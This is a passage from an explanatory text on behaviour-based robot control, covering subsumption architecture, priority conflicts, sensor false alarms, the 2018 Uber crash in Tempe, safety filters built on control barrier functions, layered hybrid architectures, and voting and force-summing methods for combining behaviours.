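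### When the right order depends on the situation

Sometimes a builder swaps the priorities of two behaviours to fix one fault, and an older fault returns. Swapping them back restores the newer fault. This usually means that each order is right in some situations, and that the behaviours' trigger conditions do not distinguish those situations.

Brooks's railway robot has this problem if it must keep its balance as well as avoid trains. If the train is 30 seconds away, balance should rank above leaving the track, because a robot lying on its side cannot leave. If the train is one second away, leaving should rank above balance, because a robot that falls beside the track still avoids the train.

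The designer can handle this by listing the same purpose twice:

```
if the train will arrive within 2 s:    throw the body clear of the track
else if the body is tipping over:       regain balance
else if a train is approaching:         walk off the track
else:                                   inspect the next tie
```

Connell's snail used the same device when DARKER repeated DARK's command at a higher rank.

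The remedy works only if the robot can measure the difference. A microphone can pick up a train without showing how far away it is or which track it is on. If the train is on the next track, leaving the track on that side could destroy the robot. Hartley and Pipitone, whom Gat quotes, also found that very similar states of the world could mean different things depending on context. For the delivery robot, a hand 30 centimetres away may belong to a passer-by or to the person collecting the parcel, and the range sensor gives the same reading for both.

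A stored value can supply the missing context. The robot sets "handing over" to true when it reaches the recipient, and the behaviour that backs away from hands checks this value. The value needs an expiry time, because the recipient may walk off without confirming the delivery, which would leave the robot in the wrong mode.

Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in 1,024 ways. A ranked list is much shorter than a table of all these combinations because each line covers many of them, but its designer still has to foresee which ones matter. Gat discusses a more thorough approach, working out the correct action for every possible state in advance, but objects that a robot often cannot know which state it is in, especially when something unexpected happens, and that such a table leaves out what the robot has just been doing. Brooks describes a control language by Elfes and Talukdar,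 written for one of Moravec's robots, in which the user writes a special handler for each plausible surprise, which helps only with the surprises the user has foreseen.

### A wrong sensor at the top of the list

If a faulty sensor feeds the highest-ranked behaviour, the robot may drive into things, or it may refuse to move.

A robot that relies on sonar can hit a smooth wall because the wall reflects sound much as a mirror reflects light. Allen had twelve sonars spaced 30 degrees apart around its body, so one always pointed within 15 degrees of square-on to a long flat wall and had a good chance of an echo. But if the robot approached the wall at a slant, the pulse from its forward sonar could glance off and not return. Collide checks only straight ahead, so it would detect nothing. Brooks let simulated pulses bounce off several walls and added noise for temperature and humidity because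 he thought a simpler simulation would lead to incorrect control programs.

Gat would have the robot remember the wall, but recommends that such memories expire after a fixed time to limit how long a mistaken one can affect the robot. A robot that remembers obstacles for five seconds will steer around a person who left four seconds ago, but not one who left an hour ago. The robot also has to correct the remembered position as it moves, since at 0.3 metres a second it travels 1.5 metres in five seconds.

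Another remedy is a second kind of sensor. Brooks cites work by Anita Flynn, who combined sonar with infrared. Sonar measures distance fairly well but covers a wide angle, while infrared gives the direction precisely and the distance very badly. The designer then has to choose what happens when they disagree. Suppose each sensor misses an obstacle in 5 per cent of checks and reports a non-existent one in 1 per cent, and that their errors are independent:

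| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Stop if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Stop only if both report one | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Stopping when either sensor triggers cuts misses to a twentieth but doubles false alarms. Requiring both to trigger nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles misses.

A bumper switch that jams in the pressed position halts the robot for good. The robot looks deadlocked, but a behaviour that watches for lack of progress cannot free it, because the stop has higher priority. If another sensor shows that the space behind is clear, the robot can test the switch by reversing slowly for 20 centimetres. A working switch should be released by then. If it is still pressed, the controller can report a fault and wait for repair. Ignoring the switch is safe only if another sensor can detect the same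 danger.

### What false alarms cost

Small error rates add up quickly in a behaviour that can stop the whole robot. Take a robot that checks for obstacles ten times a second and stays stopped for one second after each alarm. Let p be the chance that a single check gives a false alarm, and assume that the errors are independent. The robot can move only if none of the last ten checks gave an alarm, so in an empty room:

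> share of time stopped = 1 − (1 − p)^10

The robot spends about 10 per cent of its time standing still unnecessarily if p is 1 per cent, and about 40 per cent if p is 5 per cent.

The designer can require several alarms in a row before the robot stops. This greatly reduces the wasted time, but the robot then reacts later to a real obstacle:

| Alarms needed in a row | Time stopped, p = 1% | Time stopped, p = 5% | Extra delay | Extra distance at 2 m/s |
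|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 40% | None | None |
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.1 s | 0.2 m |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.12% | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |

The delays in the table are the shortest possible. If the sensor detects a real person in nine checks out of ten, the first two checks both succeed 81 per cent of the time. The robot therefore takes longer to stop in roughly one case in five.

Real sensor errors are often not independent. A shiny patch of floor may trigger the sensor at every check for as long as the robot faces it. Requiring two alarms in a row, or even 20, will not filter out this error, and a robot that stops in front of the patch may stay there.

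The figures show why designers are tempted to delay a reflex. Everyone who works with a robot that stops for nothing 40 per cent of the time will notice that it is useless, but the danger of the extra delay appears only when somebody steps in front of the robot.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental driving system that Uber had installed. That system was not a subsumption controller, but its emergency braking raised the same question of how readily a reflex should take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

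| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph (71 km/h) | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | About 45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and finally "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The software predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay |
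| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It applied when preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

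The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard without cause may be hit from behind. Uber's records for the 18 months before the crash list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say that needless braking was the cause.

If a collision was still unavoidable when the one-second delay ended, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact. It also limited how fast braking could build up, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach, longer than the time remaining. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the delay, but with that limit, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. If the limit had also been four times as high, as Uber later set it, the speed would have been about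 23 mph.

The software had lost far more time before the delay began, taking 4.4 seconds after first detecting the pedestrian to recognise the emergency. Whenever her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It also did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Making better use of her earlier positions would probably have helped more than reacting faster.

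Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. To avoid a conflict between two sets of safety behaviours, the engineers had Volvo's switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module was not designed to assign priority if both systems sent it a braking command.

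Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement to find out what its system would have done. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian function. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gave the result some support. At the speed of the crash, a standard car of the same model either avoided a moving dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

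The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a mobile phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The NTSB accepts that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but objects that combining it with a design that did not brake merely to soften an impact removed layers of protection. Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard during the suppression, yet the car gave no alert when it began. The operator was looking down at the time and looked up about a second before the impact.

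Uber later shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms at test speeds up to 25 mph. Before the crash it had tested at up to 45 mph, where a car has to react to objects much further away, so this result does not show that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's braking switched on. The two companies agreed that the circumstances would determine which system's emergency command took priority.

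### Safety filters and the return of the wall

A designer can also make the override gentler, so that a false alarm does less harm. A safety filter takes the command from an ordinary controller and changes it only as much as safety requires. Many engineers now design these filters with control barrier functions. A control barrier function h(x) gives a number for each state x of the robot. The number is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. For a robot at position x and a round pillar with centre p and radius r, it can be:

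> h(x) = |x − p|² − r²

The filter then chooses, many times a second:

> the command u closest to the ordinary command, such that dh/dt ≥ −a·h

The constant a is positive. When the robot is far from the pillar, h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, the maximum approach speed falls, reaching zero at the edge.

Safety still has absolute priority, but the filter removes only the unsafe part of the other command. A robot heading diagonally into a wall will slide along it towards its goal, whereas a ranked list would make it stop or turn away.

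If the command points straight at the wall, however, no part of it is harmless, so the filter reduces it to zero. The robot then stands still with its goal on the other side, as Allen did in 1986. Control engineers call this stopping point an undesired equilibrium.

Whether a robot stays at the point depends on which way it moves when it is slightly to one side. At a long flat wall, the remaining part of the command pulls the robot sideways, back to the place directly opposite its goal, so every robot that reaches the wall gets trapped. At a round pillar, the sideways pull leads away from the middle, so a robot that is even slightly off-centre slides round and reaches its goal. This holds for a simple robot that can drive in any direction and always heads straight for the goal.

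A round obstacle can also trap a system that uses other controllers. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter on one circular obstacle, starting the system from points evenly spread around it. With the initial controller, some of the paths ended at a stable stuck point on the obstacle's edge. After training adjusted the controller, all the paths reached the goal. A stuck point apparently remained, but it was now unstable, so nearby paths led away from it. The paper notes that no linear controller, whose command is proportional to the distance from the goal, can eliminate the stuck point, so making it unstable is the best a designer can expect with such a controller.

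Filters can also produce loops. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) lists endless cycles and unbounded paths among their known side effects. It also describes a system that would settle with the filter always on or always off, but becomes unstable because it keeps switching between the two. Testing each behaviour separately would miss this fault, which is another reason to test a layered robot with all its layers running.

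Researchers have known about the stuck points since at least 2020, when a paper cited in *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) reported in its title that these filters introduce stable undesired equilibria. Prediction has since improved. For linear systems with a flat safety boundary, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions that a designer can check before running the system. In the usual case, the designer calculates the one point where the filtered motion would be zero and checks whether the filter would be active there. If it would, the system has a stuck point. If not, the system can come to rest only at the goal. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) examines which starting points lead to the goal.

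*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions* also prevents the problem by deriving an ordinary controller that is already safe and stable, so that the filter stays inactive. The equivalent in a layered robot is a goal-seeking behaviour that plans its own way around the wall, with the avoidance behaviour needed only for unexpected obstacles. Allen's designer could have done this by giving Pathplan a map.

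These results cover linear systems or a single obstacle, but an office contains chairs, alcoves and moving people. A delivery robot with a modern safety filter can still get stuck in front of a pallet, so its builder should keep a behaviour that detects lack of progress.

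## Adding layers, and why it became difficult

Builders usually add a behaviour that detects lack of progress only after watching the robot get stuck. According to *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, this should be easy, because a new layer goes on top and "the initial working system need never be changed". Allen partly supports this claim, since its wandering layer required only two small changes to the first layer's wiring.

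The promise covers only adding new layers, not going back to improve an old one once newer layers depend on it.

### What a higher layer takes from a lower one

Brooks allows each new layer to read data from the layers below and to insert its own data into their "internal interfaces". Programmers normally keep such connections private, so that they can rework the inside of a component without affecting the rest of the program. On Allen, the later layers rely on them:

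| Later module | What it uses in an older layer | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The force signal from Feelforce | The force is on the same scale as the pull of the goal |
| Avoid | The wire from Runaway to Turn | Turn accepts an angle and a distance |
| Pathplan | The wire from Wander to Avoid | Avoid treats any heading as a pull |
| Integrate | The wheel readings, by way of Status | Forward reports every movement, even an interrupted one |

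Suppose a builder wants Allen to take less notice of distant objects, and changes the force in level 0 from 1/d² back to the 1/d⁵ of the 1985 version. At 2 metres the push falls from 0.25 to 0.03, as intended, but the push from close objects rises. With a goal pull of 4 and a threshold of 1, Avoid drives the robot towards a wall until the push reaches 3, which used to happen at 58 centimetres and now happens at 80. The robot can no longer reach a goal 70 centimetres from the wall, although the builder did not change Avoid or Pathplan.

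Brooks's rule of never altering a finished layer protects the later layers that connect to it as well as the tested code. The rule is hard to keep when a robot gets new wheels or a better sonar. Brooks lists eight levels of competence. If each layer can connect to every older one, a change could affect any of 28 pairs of layers, compared with seven pairs if each layer connects only to the one directly beneath it.

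In the same paper, Brooks writes that when an interface becomes nearly as complex as the components it connects, the designer should rethink the interface or divide the system differently. But dividing a layered controller differently means changing finished layers, which his procedure doesn't allow.

### An aircraft and a simulation tool

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone ran into this problem with a subsumption controller that flew a simulated aircraft from take-off to landing. In their 1991 paper, which Gat quotes at length, they call poor modularity the most important fault they found and describe the other faults as side effects of it. Upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so the designers could not develop the layers independently, and the upper layers became increasingly complex. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning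 the whole controller.

A change to the vehicle can force the builder to retune more than one layer. In an invented example, a low layer holds an aircraft's nose level by moving the elevator, a hinged flap on the tail. A later layer holds the altitude by adding a correction to the elevator signal. The builder fits an elevator that is twice as effective and halves the low layer's signal to match. The later layer's correction now has twice its former effect, and the aircraft may repeatedly overshoot its altitude. If the later layer had instead sent the low layer a target nose angle, the builder would have had to retune only the low layer.

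This was one controller, flown in simulation, and another team might have divided the problem better. Brooks gives some support to this view in *Intelligence Without Reason*, where he attributes the success of the six-legged robot Genghis to finding the right division into sensor and actuator subsystems, which kept the interactions between them to a minimum. Subsumption is then workable for a builder who can find such a division, but Brooks also concedes much of Hartley and Pipitone's point, since the architecture itself does not limit the interactions.

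Arnold (1989), in *Experiences with the subsumption architecture*, had raised related concerns two years before them. Arnold built a simulator for testing subsumption designs and used two sample layers to illustrate the difficulties, which included duplicated code, how to divide a problem, the complexity of large systems and the capacity for abstract reasoning. Allen has a small case of duplication, because Runaway and Avoid each contain a step that turns a force into a motor command. Two layers are enough to reveal such problems but too few to measure how fast they grow.

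### Behaviours that meet only at the output

Connell responded by removing the wires between behaviours, a change that Brooks, in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, says "purified" the original scheme. On Herbert, the can-collecting robot, each behaviour read the sensors for itself and sent its commands to a fixed-priority network that drove the motors. A builder could rewrite the internals of one behaviour without checking whether another had a wire into it.

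The behaviours still had to work together, and they did so through the robot's surroundings and its own body. Brooks describes how Herbert picked up a can:

1. The can-finding behaviour drove the robot until its arm was lined up with the can, and sent no message to the arm.
2. The arm behaviours monitored the wheels, and started to reach when the wheels stopped turning.
3. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed.
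4. When the hand had grasped something, the arm drew back.

Nothing in this sequence depended on expecting what would come next, so a person could put a can straight into the hand and the arm would draw back as usual. Herbert found its way home similarly, using rules such as "when going south through a door, turn left". The distance between its fingers determined which set of rules applied, so with a can in its hand it followed the rules for the return journey. No behaviour stored anything for longer than three seconds.

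The drawback is that behaviours still depend on each other in ways no wiring diagram shows. For example, the arm reaches when the wheels stop. If a builder installs a more accurate can-finder that keeps the robot creeping forwards to improve its aim, the wheels never quite stop and the arm never reaches. The wheels may also stop for another reason, such as a person in the way, and the arm may then reach for a can that isn't there.

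Hartley and Pipitone also tried communicating through the world and found it useful in only a few cases. For example, an aircraft 50 metres above a runway may have just taken off or be about to land. Its height and speed readings may be nearly the same in both cases, so the controller needs a record of what the aircraft has been doing.

Herbert also needed a little of that. Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, reports that the arm blocked the camera's view as it reached for a can. With no can in sight, the searching behaviour would take over, and the robot could never finish the grasp. A timer solved this by letting the grasping behaviour switch the others off for a while. Bryson counts this as a breach of the rule against memory, since the robot was in effect remembering a can it could no longer see.

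### Did subsumption reach a ceiling?

Gat argued in 1998 that Herbert, finished almost ten years earlier, appeared to mark the limit of what subsumption could achieve, because no later robot built that way had matched it. He suggested that one possible cause of this "capability ceiling" is the architecture's lack of mechanisms for managing complexity. It can combine modules only by overriding the value on one wire with a value from another. His main evidence for this cause is Hartley and Pipitone's experience.

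Gat sets Herbert against two robots with a different kind of layering. Tooth, completed in the summer of 1989, measured 30 by 20 centimetres and had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for polystyrene coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Rocky III did a similar job outdoors a year later. Both were far more reliable than Herbert. In their software, a higher layer gave a lower one input or advice and left it to work out the motor commands:

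```
override:   goal layer -- "turn 40° left, drive 1 m" --> wheels
            (the avoidance layer's command is blocked)

advice:     goal layer -- "the goal is 40° to the left" --> avoidance layer
            avoidance layer -- command --> wheels
```

With advice, a builder can change how the avoidance layer works, provided it still accepts a direction to the goal. Some dependencies remain, since an avoidance layer that keeps the robot 80 centimetres from walls will still put some goals out of reach, whatever direction the goal layer sends. Subsumption wiring can also carry advice. Allen's Pathplan sent headings to Avoid, which adjusted them for obstacles, and the steering machine on Genghis only wrote a number into an older machine. Brooks had used advice in places, and the designers of Tooth and Rocky III made it standard practice.

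The comparison also does little to explain why Herbert was unreliable. As Gat acknowledges, Herbert had the harder task, because it had to find its cans with a laser-based vision system. It also had a hardware fault that no architecture could have fixed. Brooks records that its chips worked loose in their sockets, on average after no more than 15 minutes. If these failures occurred at random, at most about half of ten-minute runs would have avoided one (e^(−10/15) ≈ 0.51). Brooks adds that Herbert once completed the whole task, from searching to returning with a can.

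The lack of successors may also be due to how few people tried. Bryson finds that relatively few robots followed subsumption strictly. Most roboticists, even in Brooks's own laboratory, preferred to develop their own architecture or to work without a fully specified one. This partly supports Gat, since builders seldom abandon a method that works well for them. But Bryson's examples mostly added memory. Polly, a tour-guide robot, stored its current destination and the tour's starting point, and another robot, Toto, learned a map. Lack of memory and lack of structure are different faults, and fixing one may not fix the other.

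In a fair test, two teams would program the same robot for the same task, one using overriding and the other using advice. The testers would then replace the wheels and compare how much code each team had to change. Gat offers no such comparison, so the ceiling remains a plausible interpretation of a short history.

In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks says that nobody knew how well such schemes would scale, and that builders had no analytic tools for predicting conflicts between the behaviours they combined. He also had no theory to show whether a fixed or a changeable order would better meet his requirements for choosing between behaviours. He reports a major criticism of his 1986 scheme, that its programming language did not make priorities explicit. A builder adding a layer had to work out the order from the wiring. His later Behavior Language let programmers state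 when a behaviour should be active, and translated the program into a subsumption network with fixed priorities that the programmer never saw.

### Three layers, three kinds of memory

Tooth and Rocky III were seriously limited because nobody could give them a different task without rewriting their control program. In about 1991, at least three groups found similar remedies more or less independently, and Gat and Connell each belonged to one of these groups. All three designs had fast reflexes, a slow planner, and a part between them that selected behaviours.

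Gat explains the division by the kind of memory each part holds. Stored information causes trouble when it no longer matches the world, and a wrong prediction causes a different kind of trouble from an old observation. He therefore separates them:

| Part | Memory | Work | On Gat's robot Alfred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | None, or memory that soon expires | Links sensors to motors in fast, continuous loops | Slowing, stopping, following walls |
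| Sequencer | Records of the past | Chooses which behaviours run and sets their parameters | Recording its turns and which doors it had tried |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Does slow work such as planning | Planning routes, finding its place on a map |

Speed matters as well as memory. Alfred found its place by comparing its past turns with a map. This involves no prediction, but Gat put it in the deliberator because it required a search. The controller has to finish each calculation within a short, fixed time, while the deliberator may take so long that the robot changes behaviour several times before it gets an answer.

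Alfred was a cylinder 30 centimetres across with twelve sonars. Its controller always ran a safety routine, which in outline was:

```
if it hit something while driving forwards:   back up slowly for a few seconds
else if it hit something while reversing:     stop for a few seconds
else if an obstacle is very close in front:   stop
else if an obstacle is fairly close:          slow down
else:                                         speed up gradually
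```

This is fixed-priority arbitration, kept for the part of the job where speed matters most and the right order of priority is fairly clear. It could not settle every steering decision. If an obstacle was on the left, the controller turned the robot right, but if one was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a side and did not turn. Gat leaves that choice to the sequencer. When Alfred was wandering, the robot turned one way and then the other through growing angles until it could drive on. This required remembering the last angle, which a controller without memory cannot do.

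In 1993 Alfred entered a contest in which robots had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had an accurate map but not its starting position. It drove to the nearest object and followed its edge for two metres to check that the object was a wall. It then kept following the wall, recording each turn until the sequence fitted only one place on the map. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, and one person had written all its contest code in three days. That is impressive evidence of how quickly a designer could build a new task from existing behaviours. But the maze suited a robot that was good at following walls, and somebody had to tell Alfred when a coffeepot was near because it could not detect one.

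The three-layer design kept subsumption's use of simple behaviours as building blocks and its fast loops, which keep running while a planner works. Connell based his sequencer on subsumption. The connections between the parts changed, however. A sequencer selects a behaviour and sets its parameters without interfering with its wiring. Designers disagreed about whether the planner or the sequencer should be in charge. In 3T, the planner produces plans for the sequencer to carry out, whereas in Gat's ATLANTIS the sequencer queries the planner when it needs information.

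Brooks was unimpressed by the idea of putting a planner on top of reactive behaviours. He argued that such hybrids gained a little performance from the reactive part but only postponed the limitations of reasoning. Some people had suggested that he privately accepted the need for a hybrid and was exaggerating to win converts. He denied this and wrote that his approach could be extended to cover the whole of intelligence.

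### How much a robot needs to represent

Brooks was confident because, he argued, most of what people do all day is routine action in a fairly harmless world, with little planning or problem-solving. A robot doing such things can often manage without a complete model of its surroundings, using descriptions tied to itself and the present moment. To avoid a collision, the delivery robot needs to register "the person in front of me now", but not whether this is the same person as two minutes ago.

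It does make a difference when the robot hands over a parcel. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) uses cases like this to question whether 97 per cent of human activity can do without concepts, as Brooks's position implies. For Kirsh, having a concept means recognising what different things have in common and being able to combine that with other ideas. Someone with the concept "red" can think of a red apple or red paint, even when neither is present.

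Kirsh grants that a creature can go a long way without concepts. Doing a jigsaw is hard for the eyes but easy for the intellect, because a piece that fits now will still fit later, and the player never has to think ahead. An activity of this kind suits a layered controller well. Kirsh then lists activities in which the present scene does not contain enough information to determine the right action:

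- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the range of the senses
- seeing a situation from outside one's own viewpoint, as in following a new recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper a parcel needs
- creative activity, including much of language.

Making tea combines both kinds. Reflexes may be enough for pouring and stirring, but somebody first has to work out how many cups, saucers and biscuits the guests will need.

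Kirsh argues that narrowly tuned behaviours can force a builder to add more layers. A grasping behaviour tuned to a streak of red and a shiny rim will pick up cola cans, but coffee cups may need another layer. A more abstract description of shape could cover both. Kirsh also doubts that any simple ranking can settle a choice between many desires. A robot choosing a midnight snack can rank hunger above thirst, but taste, appearance, comfort and diet matter too, so it has to weigh them against each other, as it would speed and energy.

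Brooks replied to critics that he had rejected only traditional representation, with its central store of symbols. His best evidence was Toto, a robot Maja Matarić built at MIT. As Toto wandered through offices, it assigned a small group of state machines to represent each new landmark it detected, such as a long wall or a corridor, and linked that group to those for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the landmark at the destination. The signal spread from neighbour to neighbour, adding up the distance, until it reached the landmark where the robot was and indicated which way to go. The route was computed within the map, without a separate program to read it.

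Kirsh finished revising the paper in January 1988, before Toto existed, and Toto weakens part of the argument. The robot could head for a place beyond the range of its sensors without using symbols. But it could not take advice, or apply what it knew about one corridor to a building it had never visited. Its map was useful only for finding routes. Kirsh's objection therefore still applies to tasks in which a robot must use the same knowledge in several ways, including much of what people want from a household robot.

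Brooks called the dispute an empirical question, to be settled by what people managed to build.

### What current architectures keep

Hybrid designs have largely prevailed in engineering. *Physical AI*, published in October 2026, describes neither reaction nor planning as sufficient alone. It recommends layers that work on different time scales, from balance and motor limits at the bottom, through short movements and the choice of skills, up to the goals of a whole mission. Urgent work, such as keeping the motors stable, must not wait for planning. Brooks would recognise the layers and the separation of urgent work from planning, but the design contains far more stored models than he wanted.

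The connections between layers in current designs look more like Tooth's than Allen's. Higher layers set the parameters of lower ones, which report back whether a request is feasible, how far they have got and what has gone wrong. A local controller accepts a goal only within limits that its designers have verified, and it may modify or reject a command that threatens the robot's balance or brings it too close to an obstacle. Allen had no wire to report such a rejection, so Pathplan could keep a goal that lay behind a wall. In a delivery robot with the current design, a lower layer could report at once that the corridor is blocked, and the planner could choose another.

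*Physical AI* also calls for designers to state what each connection carries, including units, update rates, tolerances and failure conditions. Such a description of Allen's force signal would have included its scale and formula, so a builder about to change the formula would have known to check Avoid.

Instead of using priority rules, designers can also settle disagreements between layers through optimisation within fixed limits, or with a supervisor that switches between controllers. Behaviour trees, which organise tasks as branching lists of conditions and actions, are a common way to choose between skills. For safety functions, the monograph recommends an independent monitor that can override the rest of the system. Like Allen's halt signal, this leaves the final decision about a dangerous movement to a simple, separate part of the system.

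## Choosing another way to combine behaviours

An independent monitor can block a dangerous movement, but the robot still needs a good alternative. A ranked list often supplies a poor one, because each behaviour outputs a single command and the list passes on the command from the highest-ranked active behaviour unchanged. Several other rules for combining behaviours use more of the information the behaviours compute.

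### One obstacle and five headings

Suppose an obstacle is directly ahead of a robot and its goal is to the right. The robot can take any of five headings, with negative angles to the left. Two behaviours, Avoid and Goal, each score every heading, and higher scores are better. Unlike Allen's Avoid module, this one ignores the goal.

| Heading | −60° | −30° | 0° | +30° | +60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
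| Avoid | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Goal | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

If Avoid has priority, the robot takes Avoid's favourite heading, −60 degrees. It misses the obstacle but drives away from the goal.

A designer could instead treat the two favourite headings as arrows, each as long as its score, and add them:

> forwards: 0.9 cos 60° + 1.0 cos 30° ≈ 1.32
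>
> to the right: −0.9 sin 60° + 1.0 sin 30° ≈ −0.28

The resulting heading is about 12 degrees to the left, so the robot drives almost straight at the obstacle, although either preferred heading would have missed it.

Adding the scores for each heading gives the best answer, +60 degrees, which is clear of the obstacle and roughly towards the goal. Neither behaviour scored this heading highest, so no rule that uses only each behaviour's top-scoring heading could have chosen it. Suppression discards all of the losing behaviour's scores and the winning behaviour's scores for its lower-ranked headings. Here Avoid scored +60 degrees only 0.1 below its top-scoring heading.

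Kaminka's lecture notes, *Command and Behavior Fusion*, give a similar example. An avoidance behaviour accepts any heading from 20 to 160 degrees and prefers 90, while a goal-seeking behaviour accepts −30 to 30 and prefers 0. Both behaviours accept headings between 20 and 30 degrees, but the robot never takes one, whichever behaviour overrides the other.

The problem comes from passing on a single command, and fixing it doesn't require changing the order of priority. Suppose Avoid rules out every heading it scores below 0.5, and Goal then chooses from the rest. Only −60 and +60 degrees remain, and Goal picks +60. Avoid still has absolute priority, and the designer doesn't need to decide how many points of safety a point of progress is worth.

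This arrangement suits avoidance because avoidance is mainly about where not to go. Tyrrell (1993) calls such problems "proscriptive" in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*. In Tyrrell's example, an animal has a hazard on one side and food on another. If it considers only the hazard, it moves directly away and misses the food, but if it also considers the food, it can move towards it and still avoid the hazard.

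### Adding forces

Oussama Khatib introduced the best-known form of vector summing in the mid-1980s. The goal attracts the robot, obstacles repel it, and the robot moves along the sum of the forces. Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, built whole sets of behaviours this way. Each behaviour, which Arkin calls a motor schema, contributes one vector to the sum. Allen's Avoid module had already done the same on a small scale when it added a force to a heading.

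Vector summing usually works better than the 12-degree result suggests. A force field pushes the robot directly away from an obstacle, not towards a preferred escape heading. With a backward push of 0.8 and a pull of 1.0 towards +30 degrees, the sum is 0.07 forwards and 0.5 to the right, so the robot turns about 82 degrees to the right and starts to go round the obstacle. The method fails when the obstacle lies exactly between the robot and the goal, because the forces then cancel and the robot gets stuck.

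Kaminka describes how a trapped robot can escape by moving randomly, which makes it unsteady, or by using a method from Tucker Balch and Ronald Arkin. In their method, places the robot has already visited repel it, so the repulsion grows stronger the longer it stays in a trap. This needs a memory of past positions, which a purely reactive controller doesn't have.

Adding forces also works for more complicated bodies. Arkin and MacKenzie's *Planning to Behave* describes a robot arm on a wheeled base. The goal pulls on the hand with a constant force, and the base follows. Obstacles push on every nearby link and joint. The controller converts these forces into turning forces on the joints, adds them and moves each joint accordingly.

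A planner chooses the behaviours and sets their parameters for the expected surroundings. Arkin and MacKenzie report that without the planner, somebody had to reconfigure the robot by hand for each new environment or accept worse performance from general settings. So the designer of a force-based robot has to choose the strengths of the behaviours instead of their order of priority, and the right strengths depend on where the robot is.

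### Voting on every command

Julio Rosenblatt and David Payton proposed in 1989 that each behaviour should score every possible command, as in the table of five headings. Rosenblatt later developed the idea into DAMN, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, which drove the Navlab vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. Rosenblatt (1997) stresses that DAMN combines votes without averaging commands, so votes for passing an obstacle on opposite sides don't steer the vehicle into it.

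In DAMN, each behaviour gives every steering command a vote between −1 and +1. A central program multiplies the votes by a weight for each behaviour and adds them:

> V(a) = w_1·v_1(a) + w_2·v_2(a) + … + w_n·v_n(a)

Here v_i(a) is behaviour i's vote for command a, and w_i is its weight. After smoothing between neighbouring commands, the vehicle carries out the command with the highest total. Behaviours can vote at different rates, so a slow route planner can influence the steering without holding up a fast obstacle reflex. The planner might vote once every ten seconds and the reflex ten times a second.

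The result need not depend on precise weights. If Avoid has weight w and Goal has weight 1 − w, the robot chooses +60 degrees for any w between 0.25 and about 0.89. Below that range it takes the heading Goal scores highest, and above it the heading Avoid scores highest, as it would under a fixed priority. DAMN vehicles reached their goals and avoided obstacles with weights of 0.75 for avoidance and 0.25 for the goal, and also with 0.9 and 0.1. In the five-heading example, these two settings would send the robot safely past opposite sides of the obstacle.

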